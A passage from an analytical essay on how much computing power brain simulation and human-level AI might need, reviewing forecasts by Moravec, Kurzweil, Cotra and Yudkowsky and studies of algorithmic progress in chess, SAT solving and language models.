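At 300,000 FLOP per synapse, a real-time simulation of a human brain would need 3 × 10¹⁹ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the combined speed of roughly 300,000 to 3 million RTX 5090 cards. At the mouse simulation's level of detail, it would need up to 5 × 10²² to 5 × 10²³ FLOP/s, or at least fifty of the largest data centres. Estimates not based on actual simulations are far lower. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith gave a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for matching the brain's abilities and thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough.

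Much of this gap comes from idle hardware. Digital Twin Brain advances in one-millisecond steps, so 170 to 310 FLOP were available per synapse at each step. Updating a simple synapse takes only a few FLOP, so most of the machine's arithmetic capacity must have gone unused while its chips waited for data from memory or from each other. Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory and the links between chips as the main limits on simulating mammal brains. Every two years, peak arithmetic speed has roughly tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold.

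They also estimate the computing requirements by counting the operations in the model's equations. For a mouse brain they get around 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. One top data-centre chip is fast enough for that but has only 288 GB of memory. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons, so scaling up their mouse estimate gives roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, at the top of Carlsmith's range.

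Event-driven software could close more of the gap by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to reduce the computation by a few orders of magnitude. The reduction is smaller in dense networks that fire often, and neurons with detailed ion flows are hard to simulate this way.

A simulated human brain would still need too much memory for a home computer. Digital Twin Brain had 224 terabytes of graphics memory, just under 5 bytes per synapse. Even at one byte per synapse, storing 100 trillion synapses, the lowest estimate for a human brain, would fill the memory of more than 3,000 RTX 5090 cards. An AI that works differently from a brain might need far less.

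### Why these networks do not think

Simulating even a simple animal takes more than computing power. The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, which any laptop can simulate, and biologists published its wiring in 1986. The OpenWorm project has been trying to build a complete virtual worm since 2011. Its simulation can crawl, but it cannot yet find food by smell or learn from experience as a real worm does.

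A wiring map leaves out much of what determines how a nervous system behaves. When researchers stimulated neurons in living worms and watched which others responded, signals often took routes that the map did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance. Similarly, Shiu and colleagues' fly model missed the role of one cell type in feeding, and a follow-up experiment suggested that those cells depend on such chemical messengers, which the model omits.

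No wiring map of the whole human brain exists. The largest piece that anyone has imaged finely enough to see synapses is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. The first release of the data included only 104 fully checked neurons. Lu and colleagues instead used brain scans to estimate how strongly small regions are connected, and filled in the individual connections statistically.

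The specific wiring probably matters a great deal. When Shiu and colleagues randomly shuffled the connection strengths in their fly model, activating the sugar neurons triggered the mouthpart neuron in only 1 of 100 runs, compared with every run using the real strengths. A human-scale network with statistical wiring is much like the shuffled fly model. It has roughly the right amount of everything but lacks the particular connections that made the brain work.

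The properties of individual cells are also mostly unknown. The electron microscopes used for mapping show a neuron's shape but little about the molecules that determine how easily it fires. Researchers could try to infer these properties from recordings of activity, but different combinations of properties can produce the same activity, and nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. In humans, measuring billions of neurons directly is not feasible, according to *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022).

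Lu and colleagues fitted their model to fMRI scans, which track blood flow and average over hundreds of thousands of neurons. The simulated scans correlated with the real ones at 0.75 across the cortex, and the model's predictions of how people would rate emotional images correlated with their actual ratings at 0.655. These are respectable results for a model of brain scans, but a great many different networks could produce the same averages, and most of them presumably couldn't think.

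Learning is another gap. Even Zanichelli and colleagues' more detailed hardware estimate omits the lasting changes in synapses that underlie memory, so a brain simulated that way could not form new memories. Most of these networks also have no body and little to respond to. The mouse cortex was simulated at rest, and the fly's neurons are silent until someone activates them. A simulated newborn brain would not learn to do research without sensory input, however accurate its neurons were.

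### Do simulations overstate or understate the need?

A simulation shows how much computing a particular model needs on a particular machine. If someone built a whole brain emulation, a model detailed enough to behave as a particular brain would, the computing it used would be an upper limit on what human-level intelligence needs. Nobody has built one, so even the figure of 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s is not an upper limit. No simulation could establish the minimum, because a completely different program might do the same thinking with far less computing.

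Those who think simulations overstate the computing power needed, such as Byrnes, who compares them to simulating a calculator's transistors, argue that most of the computation goes into imitating biology. Some evidence supports them. The fly model predicts behaviour well with very simple neurons. Wang and colleagues (2025) left out the mouse's wiring altogether and trained an artificial neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from the visual cortex. The network could predict how the mouse's neurons would respond to new images. It seems possible to reproduce at least some of what brain tissue does without copying how it does it. However, feeding reflexes and early vision are very different from reasoning and may be unusually easy to simplify.

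The opposite view is that simple model neurons take little computing power because they leave out things the brain needs. Real neurons seem to do some of their computing in their branches, and learning depends on chemical changes that few large models include. Zanichelli and colleagues give their more detailed neurons five compartments but accept that a faithful model might need hundreds. In a 2008 study, Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain would take anywhere from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s, depending on the level of detail.

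This is a good reason to expect that copying a person's brain will take a lot of computing power. It is a weaker reason to think that AI must, because a designer who knows what a piece of biology is for can look for a way to do the same job with less computation. Nobody yet knows what most of the brain's biology is for. Zanichelli and colleagues propose to start with worms, young zebrafish and flies, collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same animals to find out which details a faithful model needs.

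## Forecasts built on brain estimates, and how they turned out

Forecasters did not wait for a working brain simulation. Since the 1970s they have taken a paper estimate of the brain's computing power, looked at how fast computers were getting cheaper, and worked out when a fast enough machine would become affordable:

date = starting year + doubling time × log₂(speed required ÷ speed affordable now) + delay for software

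In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second. A personal computer costing a little over $1,000 then ran at about 5 × 10⁸, so computers had to become 200,000 times as fast, which takes between 17 and 18 doublings. Moravec predicted that they would get there in the 2020s. Counting from 1998, the date would be 2016 if speed per dollar doubled every year, 2024 if it doubled every eighteen months, and 2033 if it doubled every two years.

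### Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil

Moravec made this calculation several times. In the 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he thought computers were about a million times too slow, that engineers could close the gap in ten years, and that human equivalence might come in the next decade. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he had been imagining a project on the scale of the Apollo programme, costing a few billion dollars. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were already sufficient and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs.

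The Apollo-scale project never happened, so Moravec based his forecast on smaller budgets. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he estimated that matching the human brain would take 10¹³ operations per second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 home computer to reach it by 2030. Ten years later he raised the estimate to 10¹⁴. He still extrapolated from the retina, whose processing takes a robot vision program about 10⁹ instructions per second, but he now scaled up to the whole brain by volume instead of by number of neurons.

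Moravec based his date on when the machine would cost $1,000 because he thought nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of real people were available. That was a mistake, because a company can copy a trained program and sell its work to millions of customers, and developers now spend far more than $20 million on a single training run. Moravec did foresee copying. He expected large computers "at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one inside a robot, to do the training and pass on the results to cheap machines. But he did not account for the factory's computer when he set his date. He allowed for slow progress in software by expecting machines to match the last human strengths only after about another half century. In *Rise of the Robots*, he wrote that they would start to rival human intelligence by 2050.

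Vinge relied on the same hardware trend. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop on thinking machines accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another thought single neurons might compute so much that computers were ten billion times too slow. Vinge conceded that, if so, the singularity might never come.

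Ray Kurzweil thought more computing speed was needed than Moravec did, and expected it sooner. The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005) quotes him as putting the requirement at 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which he expected $1,000 to buy by around 2020, and he added about nine years for software. In *Merging of Mind and Machine*, for Scientific American, he wrote that people would largely have mastered the software for intelligence by 2029, when the average personal computer would equal a thousand brains. So he expected a very large hardware overhang in people's homes.

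Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, comes from a second calculation, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs. Kurzweil projects that by the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world will spend $10¹² a year on computing. One year's purchases would then total 10²⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for all living human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone would buy that much, so the same yearly spending would add a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

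Yudkowsky raised an obvious objection with Kurzweil at a talk in about 2004. If AI reaches human level in the 2020s, it should start speeding up computer design, so why would the price trend continue unchanged for another twenty years or more? In Yudkowsky's retelling, Kurzweil answered that the AIs' faster research would keep the trend going. That could be true, but then the 2045 forecast depends on self-improvement just cancelling out the growing difficulty of making better chips, and Kurzweil had no particular reason to expect such a close match.

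In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept 2029 as his date for human-level AI, and The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* quotes him as still expecting people and machines to merge in 2045. But he had cut his estimate of the brain's speed from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁴. According to Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity*, Kurzweil's own data show that $1,000 in 2023 bought about a hundredth of the computing he had expected. The two changes cancel out, so he could keep his dates. There may be good reasons for the lower estimate, but because the forecast stayed the same when both of its main inputs changed a hundredfold, it is a weak test of either one.

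### Cotra's biological anchors

While these forecasters all asked how fast a computer must be to run a mind, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asked in 2020 how much computing it would take to train one. Her target was "transformative AI", which she defined as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five (AXRP, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, 2021).

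Nobody knew how much computing power it would take to train such a system, so Cotra made several guesses based on biology, called them anchors, and gave each one a weight.

The lifetime anchor is the computing a child's brain does before adulthood. The evolution anchor is all the computing that nervous systems have done since the first neurons, most of it in tiny animals such as nematode worms.

Cotra gave most of the weight to the neural-network anchors. She considered a network that uses about 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of experience, ten times her central estimate for the brain, and estimated the computation needed to train it with 2020 methods. Larger networks need more training examples, and her median estimate was about 22 trillion examples. Each example also takes longer if the system has to act for a long time before it finds out whether it did well. This time, which she called the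 effective horizon, runs from a second to about 17 minutes in the short version, up to twelve days in the medium version and up to 32 years in the long one. With a mid-range horizon of 32 seconds, the short version requires 22 trillion × 32 × 10¹⁶, or about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

The genome anchor assumes that the network needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, roughly 750 million. It uses a very long horizon because evolution selects changes to the genome by their effects over whole lives.

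| Anchor | Weight | Training compute with 2020 methods | Time on one of today's largest data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10²⁴ FLOP | 17 minutes |
| Neural network, short horizon | 20% | about 7 × 10³⁰ | 220 years |
| Genome | 10% | around 10³³ | 30,000 years |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | about 7 × 10³³ | 220,000 years |
| Neural network, long horizon | 15% | about 7 × 10³⁶ | 220 million years |
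| Evolution | 10% | around 10⁴¹ | 3 trillion years |

The figures in the neural-network rows are rough estimates, calculated by multiplying the midpoints of Cotra's ranges. She assigned the remaining 10 per cent of probability to all the anchors being too low.

She then halved the computing requirement every two to three years to account for better algorithms. She assumed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, that this figure would double about every two and a half years, and that developers would spend more and more on their largest training runs. According to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, she estimated a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

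A simplified version of Cotra's forecast shows which inputs matter. Suppose the requirement is 10³⁴ FLOP and somebody is willing to spend $100 billion. In 2020 that money bought 10²⁸ FLOP, a millionth of what was needed, which leaves a gap of 20 doublings. If cheaper chips and better algorithms each contribute one doubling every two and a half years, they close the gap in 25 years, by 2045. If the brain needs ten times as much computing as Cotra thought, the date is only four years later. But if algorithms improve threefold every year, the date is 2030.

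In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her forecast for transformative AI earlier, giving it a 15 per cent chance by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036, 50 per cent by 2040 and 60 per cent by 2050. Her main reason was that an AI able to automate most AI research would be enough, since it could then develop the remaining capabilities. Such a system could be smaller and could learn from shorter tasks. She had also underestimated, by nearly a factor of ten, how much computing a dollar bought in 2020.

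In a footnote to that update, Cotra guessed there was a 15 per cent chance that training transformative AI would cost less than $10 billion. Even in this low-cost case, $10 billion would buy about five million RTX 5090 consumer graphics cards at their launch price of roughly $2,000.

### One lifetime of computing

Only the lifetime anchor gives an estimate of training computation anywhere near what a home computer could do. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would probably be enough to match the brain. A person lives about 10⁹ seconds by age 32, so the brain's total by then is 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP.

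Developers passed this figure years ago. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4 in 2025. Those amounts equal about 20 and 500 lifetimes of computing, respectively.

| Training run | FLOP | One RTX 5090 | Eight-chip server | One of the largest data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lifetime at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10²⁴ | 160 years | 4 years | 17 minutes |
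| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 years | 80 years | 6 hours |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 79,000 years | 2,000 years | 6 days |

These times are for a card running at peak speed, and real training would take two to three times as long. With Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴, a lifetime of computation comes to 10²³ FLOP, which would take the card 16 years.

Neither GPT-4 nor Grok 4 made the world economy grow ten times faster, so as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime is clearly not enough with the methods their developers used. This holds even if the brain runs at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range. At that speed, a lifetime is 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of what it took to train Grok 4.

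One explanation is that the brain has a far better way of learning. In that case, better software could still bring training down to 10²⁴ FLOP or less, which would make the eight-chip server worth considering. Another is that evolution has already done much of the training before a baby is born. Readers debated this in the LessWrong comments on *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*. One argued that nearly all of the finished brain must come from experience, because the genome contains far too little information to specify the brain's synapses, while a person takes in something like 10¹⁵ bits by the age of 32.

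That reply seems right about where the information comes from, but it doesn't establish how hard the starting point is to find. A good learning method might fit into a few pages of code and still take an enormous search to discover, and the lifetime anchor leaves out evolution's search. But somebody who already had the method would need only the computing in the lifetime estimate, so the first person to train such a system at home could be using a method that somebody else found with a data centre.

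### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thought the whole approach was hopeless. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021), he argued with imaginary versions of Moravec, Kurzweil and Cotra's colleagues. He said the date of AGI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a mind takes at each level of knowledge. In his view, forecasters have a graph of computing but none of the knowledge, and almost no information about how the computing requirement falls as knowledge grows. The brain provides a single data point about what evolution needed, using methods quite unlike an engineer's.

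Yudkowsky compared forecasting AGI from the brain's computing power to forecasting it from the brain's energy use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year in which engineers learned to supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy differently. They also use computation differently, and Yudkowsky thought forecasts based on computing power seemed reasonable only because we know so little about that difference.

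He was also confident that a skilled enough builder could make a human-level mind with fewer operations per second than the brain puts to good use. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, while a chip can perform billions of steps one after another. A fast sequential machine can imitate many slow parallel ones, but the reverse is not generally true. This is a decent argument that a human-level mind needs fewer operations per second than the brain uses. His weaker argument was that the brain uses about half a million times as much energy as physics requires for its computation. That figure concerns the energy used per operation and is little help in estimating how many operations thinking takes. Neither argument helps predict when someone will find the more efficient design, which was his own complaint about Moravec.

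Yudkowsky is a little unfair to Moravec in presenting him as predicting strong AI for 2010. *Mind Children* gave that date for a supercomputer and 2030 for a cheap machine. Yudkowsky also includes his own failed forecast from 1999, that the most realistic estimate for a seed AI's takeoff was 2020.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that Yudkowsky had mistaken a bound for a prediction. He argued that if training a brain-sized network at enormous expense would work, and would become affordable by the middle of the century, then transformative AI would probably exist by then. Cotra did not have to believe that developers would use that method, so on this reading the objection that somebody may find a cheaper one is correct but does not undermine her argument.

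I think Karnofsky's reading of the anchors as a bound is the best way to use them, but most readers took 2052 as the central estimate and planned around it. If a method that needs less computing power is likely to turn up first, the central estimate should be earlier than the bound, as Yudkowsky said.

Alexander's 2022 essay, subtitled "A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work", paraphrases the dispute between Cotra's side and Yudkowsky, and Scene Wiki's *Bio Anchors* reproduces the paraphrase. Cotra's side says the method does not always put AGI thirty years away, because it would also have pointed to around 2050 if somebody had applied it in earlier years. Yudkowsky answers that two years before the end of the world, somebody will publish another such estimate, which will give thirty years and be no more informative than Cotra's.

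### Which of Cotra's inputs were wrong

Alexander returned to the question in February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Using a 2025 review by John Crox that compared the forecasts with Epoch AI's data, he found that Cotra had been close on spending and the price of computing. She had not accounted for training runs getting longer, which added somewhat to the total. Her large error was expecting algorithms to become only about 30 per cent more efficient each year, when the estimate for the following years was 200 per cent, a threefold improvement. Combined with a 3.6-fold annual increase in computing, this made the effective computing available for training grow almost elevenfold a year.

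Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other. Her main source was a study of image classifiers from 2012 to 2019. She assumed slower progress than the study found, because she thought researchers would improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on something as broad as transformative AI. The blogger Nostalgebraist had pointed to this weakness early on. A commenter on *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project* noted that even her 2022 update, which gave many reasons for shorter timelines, did not simply raise the figure.

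Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which let AI speed up AI research, moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model with Epoch AI's figures gives 2030. Astral Codex Ten argues that the anchors mattered less, because the lowest and highest roughly cancel out, and keeping only the one for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would hardly change the answer.

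Alexander concludes that Cotra's forecast would have looked prescient if it had used the right growth rates for computing and algorithmic efficiency, and that correcting algorithmic efficiency alone would have brought it very close. That is too generous, because 2030 has not happened yet. He is comparing the corrected forecast with the expectations of people in early 2026 who were looking at the same trends. Cotra got the growth of algorithmic efficiency wrong and the growth of spending right, but nobody can yet say whether 10³⁴ FLOP was a good guess for what transformative AI needs. The forecast's 50 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2052 is still compatible with everything that has happened.

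His argument about the paradigm change Yudkowsky expected is better supported. So far, progress has come mainly from scaling up and refining neural networks, not from a new kind of AI that made the old measurements useless.

### The hardware arrived

The older forecasts are easier to check, because most of the hardware dates have passed.

| Milestone | Forecast | What happened | AI at about that time |
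|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ operations per second in a $10 million supercomputer | Moravec: before 2010 | 2004, for about $6 million | The best self-driving car in a desert race covered under eight miles |
| 10¹⁶ per second in a supercomputer | Kurzweil: by 2010 | 2011 | IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* |
| 10¹⁶ per second for $1,000 | Kurzweil: around 2020 | About 100 times short in 2023 | GPT-4 |
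| 10¹⁴ per second for about $1,000 | Moravec: 2020s | About 2025, counting only the graphics card | Language models that write working software |
| Simulation of an entire human brain | Kurzweil: 2025 | Not yet | |

Moravec himself recorded the 2004 machine, a cluster of 1,100 Apple computers at Virginia Tech. The supercomputer arrived several years earlier than he had predicted, and the home computer arrived on time. Grace (2015) of AI Impacts had found that prices were roughly on his curve at the halfway point. The supercomputer Kurzweil predicted arrived a year late. His predictions about cheap computers and brain simulation, listed in Computerwoche's *Ray Kurzweil It Will Be Everything*, were less accurate.

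Even Moravec's forecast succeeded only on speed. He also thought that a human-equivalent machine needs a byte of memory for each synapse, about 3,000 times what an RTX 5090 has. Modern graphics cards fit quite well his description of computers with too little memory for their speed, which he wrote "seem fast, but unnecessarily limited to small programs".

### Late software or too little hardware?

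If 10¹³ operations per second are enough for a human-level mind, the necessary hardware has existed since 2004. McCarthy's side can argue that nobody has written the right program in the more than twenty years since, while the other side can argue that Moravec's estimate was too low and the hardware was never powerful enough. Either explanation would account for the delay, so the delay alone cannot settle the dispute.

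In one sense software really was the limit, because the 2004 cluster could have run a present-day model that would have been by far the most capable AI in the world at the time. The 30-billion-parameter model described earlier takes about 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, so the cluster had enough computing power for over 150 tokens per second. Its 1,100 computers also had far more than the 60 GB of memory the model needs. Communication between the computers would have made the actual speed much lower.

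But nobody in 2004 could have produced that model. Training it on 15 trillion tokens takes 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have kept the cluster busy for more than 8,000 years. The missing software consisted mostly of trained parameters, which take a very large computer to produce, so getting the software depended largely on getting more hardware.

Moravec's remark about the factory implies a better forecast than the one he published. A training computer a thousand times as powerful as his 10¹⁴ robot brain would run at 10¹⁷ instructions per second and do almost 10²⁴ operations in a hundred days, about one lifetime at Carlsmith's rate. The fastest supercomputers reached 10¹⁷ operations per second between 2016 and 2018, and in 2020 OpenAI trained GPT-3, the first language model to impress a wide public, with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3 also depended on the transformer, which researchers invented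 in 2017, and it was far from human level. Still, capable AI followed the hardware needed to train it much more closely than the hardware needed to run it.

The record therefore counts against the simplest version of the software view, in which a machine as fast as a brain needs only a clever program. It counts less against the view that much better learning methods exist. Developers have needed hundreds of lifetimes of computing to train systems that still lack some human abilities, so either the brain gets more out of each operation or it starts with something developers have not worked out how to build in. A home computer now has roughly the speed Moravec thought was needed. Training a mind on it in one year would have to take no more than about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is less than a hundredth of a lifetime at Carlsmith's rate and about 1/80,000 of what Grok 4 took.

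## Measurements of algorithmic progress

Grok 4's training run used 80,000 times as much computation as one graphics card can do in a year. The faster software improves, the sooner it would close that gap. Researchers have measured the rate of improvement for several kinds of program.

Software and hardware have improved together, so measuring progress in one requires holding the other constant. One way is to run an old program and a new one on the same machine. Another is to choose a level of performance, such as a given strength at chess, and compare how much computation each program needs to reach it. Both methods can mislead because programmers write for the machines of their day. An old program may leave most of a new chip idle, and new programs are not tuned for old chips.

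### Chess and logic puzzles

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace collected performance records for logic problems, board games, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulation, scheduling and similar optimisation problems, and machine learning. Where she could separate the effects of software and hardware, better software had usually contributed about 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware. Chess programs, for example, had gained around 50 points a year on the Elo rating scale for four decades, and hardware seemed to account for roughly half of that. Some of the fastest improvements are probably not typical, because people had singled out those problems for having improved so much.

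In 1997, IBM needed Deep Blue, a supercomputer with hundreds of custom chess chips, to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, estimated that Stockfish, a free modern chess program, would play at that level on a 486, an ordinary PC processor of 1994. He also found that chess programs built on neural networks lose more of their strength on slow machines than older kinds of program do.

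*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared twenty-year-old SAT solvers running on new computers with new solvers running on twenty-year-old computers. A SAT solver looks for a way to make a long list of logical conditions true at once, which engineers use to check chip designs, among other things. The paper found that twenty years of better algorithms had improved performance at least as much as twenty years of better hardware.

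So computers of the 1990s could do far more than their owners knew, which is the hardware overhang that Shulman and Sandberg described. But developers needed later machines to find the software. Stockfish's developers test proposed changes by having volunteers' computers play thousands of games, and these tests have used thousands of years of processor time. A 486 could run the finished program but could never have completed those tests. Chess and SAT solving also have easy, exact tests of success, which AI research mostly lacks.

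### Estimates for language models

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token of a text, so lower is better. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) started from a standard formula that predicts the loss from the size of the model and the amount of training text:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain however large both became. The other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues modeled better software as if it increased N and D by factors that grew exponentially over time. They fitted the formula to published models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the training compute needed for a given loss fell to about a third of its previous level each year, a reduction of roughly 22,000-fold over the period.

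This covers only pre-training, the main stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow, has since become a large part of AI development. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists two estimates for the whole process: 3.5-fold a year, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and tenfold a year, by Anson Ho. Ho's figure comes from *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay for Epoch AI that also reviews the other estimates.

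Some much higher estimates come from "catch-up" comparisons, which track how little training compute later models need to match an earlier model's ability. Aaron Scher's 2025 study found a median reduction of 16-fold a year. A 2025 study by Ho and colleagues found 6-fold, 10-fold or 20-fold, depending on the method.

| Estimate | What it mainly measures | Yearly fall in training compute | Range |
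|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, by loss | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 3- to 3.5-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training, by benchmark | 6- to 20-fold | 2 to 400 |
| Scher, 2025 | Catching up with earlier models | 16-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Ho's best guess for Epoch AI, 2026 | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

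The ranges are wide partly because data are scarce. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks become too easy after a few years. Estimates based on only a handful of models can be absurd. GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after xAI released Grok 4, had similar abilities but used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, it would amount to a 240 million-fold gain in a year.

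Catch-up figures are also higher because later developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation, and the comparison usually leaves out the computing power used to train the large model. Distillation reduces the computing power needed to match existing abilities but doesn't produce abilities beyond them. Someone who wants last year's abilities on a home computer can therefore expect something like the catch-up rate, but a self-improving AI couldn't rely on that rate indefinitely, because there would eventually be no more capable model to copy.

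The statistical estimates have a different weakness. Ho and colleagues assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time, which is false. If the developers with the most computing power also had the best software, the estimate of how much each contributed to their success would be wrong. Whitfill has argued that the true rate of progress could therefore be as much as nine times slower. Ho, who led the study, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in the essay for Epoch AI.

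### Gains that grow with scale

If algorithms became ten times as efficient every year, DeepSeek-V3, released at the end of 2024, would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Yet the two networks have broadly similar designs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the individual inventions responsible for the efficiency gains.

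They began with ablations, experiments that replace one part of a modern system with its older equivalent. Their modern system was a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. For each swap, they measured how much more computing the network needed to reach the same loss. A newer way of encoding word order reduced the computing needed by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function (the simple formula each artificial neuron applies to its input) reduced it by a factor of 1.17. Moving the step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a steady range reduced it by a factor of 1.87, and simplifying that step reduced it by a further factor of 1.09. A better optimiser, the rule for adjusting parameters during training, reduced it by a factor of 1.67. Changes to the schedule that sets the size of those adjustments saved less than 5 per cent.

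Multiplying the separate savings, including those from the switch to the transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an LSTM, the leading kind of language network before the transformer, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T. Removing one part at a time therefore exaggerates what each part contributed. Even with generous allowances for better data and other improvements they did not test, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale, far below 22,000-fold.

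They then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes and measured how fast the loss fell towards its floor. The distance to the floor shrank in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.093 for the transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. By these figures, halving the distance takes about 1,700 times as much compute for a transformer and about 31,000 times as much for an LSTM, so the transformer's advantage in compute grows about 18-fold with each halving.

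Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the size of a notable 2023 training run, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training text, known as Chinchilla scaling after a DeepMind model, accounts for a further factor of 3.7. Both gains depend on scale, and together they make up 88 per cent of the total when measured logarithmically. All other improvements contribute a factor of 2.6.

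In a later post, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach adds an estimate for runs of 10¹⁸ FLOP. The table shows the gains at three scales and how long each run would take on a home computer at peak speed.

| Size of training run | Gain, 2012–2023 | Yearly gain | Time on one RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | about 20-fold | 1.3-fold | 50 seconds |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | about 155-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.4 hours |
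| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | about 3,360-fold | 2.1-fold | 2 years |

Cunningham and colleagues summarise the contrast as 1.5-fold progress a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. The revised paper's figures are slightly closer together, but still show faster progress at the frontier. At the smallest scale, software improved more slowly than chips, which improve 32-fold in ten years by the usual version of Moore's law.

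The last column is more encouraging for a home computer than it looks, because a single two-year training run would reach the scale where the gains were largest. Research is harder because it takes many runs. Dividing a year of the card's time among a hundred experiments leaves each with about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a scale at which the period's improvements helped much less.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

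The largest transformer in these scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figures extrapolate the trend by roughly four orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, the total gain could range from 485-fold to nearly 36,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that more careful tuning might have made the LSTMs scale better. Cunningham and colleagues write that the study shows "conclusively" that progress has favoured large scale, which is too strong for an extrapolation of this length. In most versions of the calculation, though, the scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain.

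If that is right, some of what people measure as software progress is really hardware progress. Gundlach and colleagues calculate what would happen if developers invented nothing new and trained the same design with more computing every year. Their example is the mixture-of-experts transformer, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Its efficiency stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer but appears to grow 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, and that growth would stop on fixed hardware.

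Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which capability equals compute multiplied by either compute or algorithm quality, whichever is smaller. With compute fixed at 100 units, raising algorithm quality from 10 to 100 makes the system ten times as capable, but raising it further has no effect. After that point, an AI would need more compute to keep improving itself.

There is also good reason to doubt that past progress is a fair guide, because developers expected more computing power every year and looked for methods that would use it. Researchers who knew their hardware would never grow would look for methods that work well in small training runs, as some university laboratories already do. An AI improving itself on one card would have strong reason to do the same. Nobody knows how much it would find, because the industry has put very little effort into looking for such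 methods.

### Training GPT-2 again

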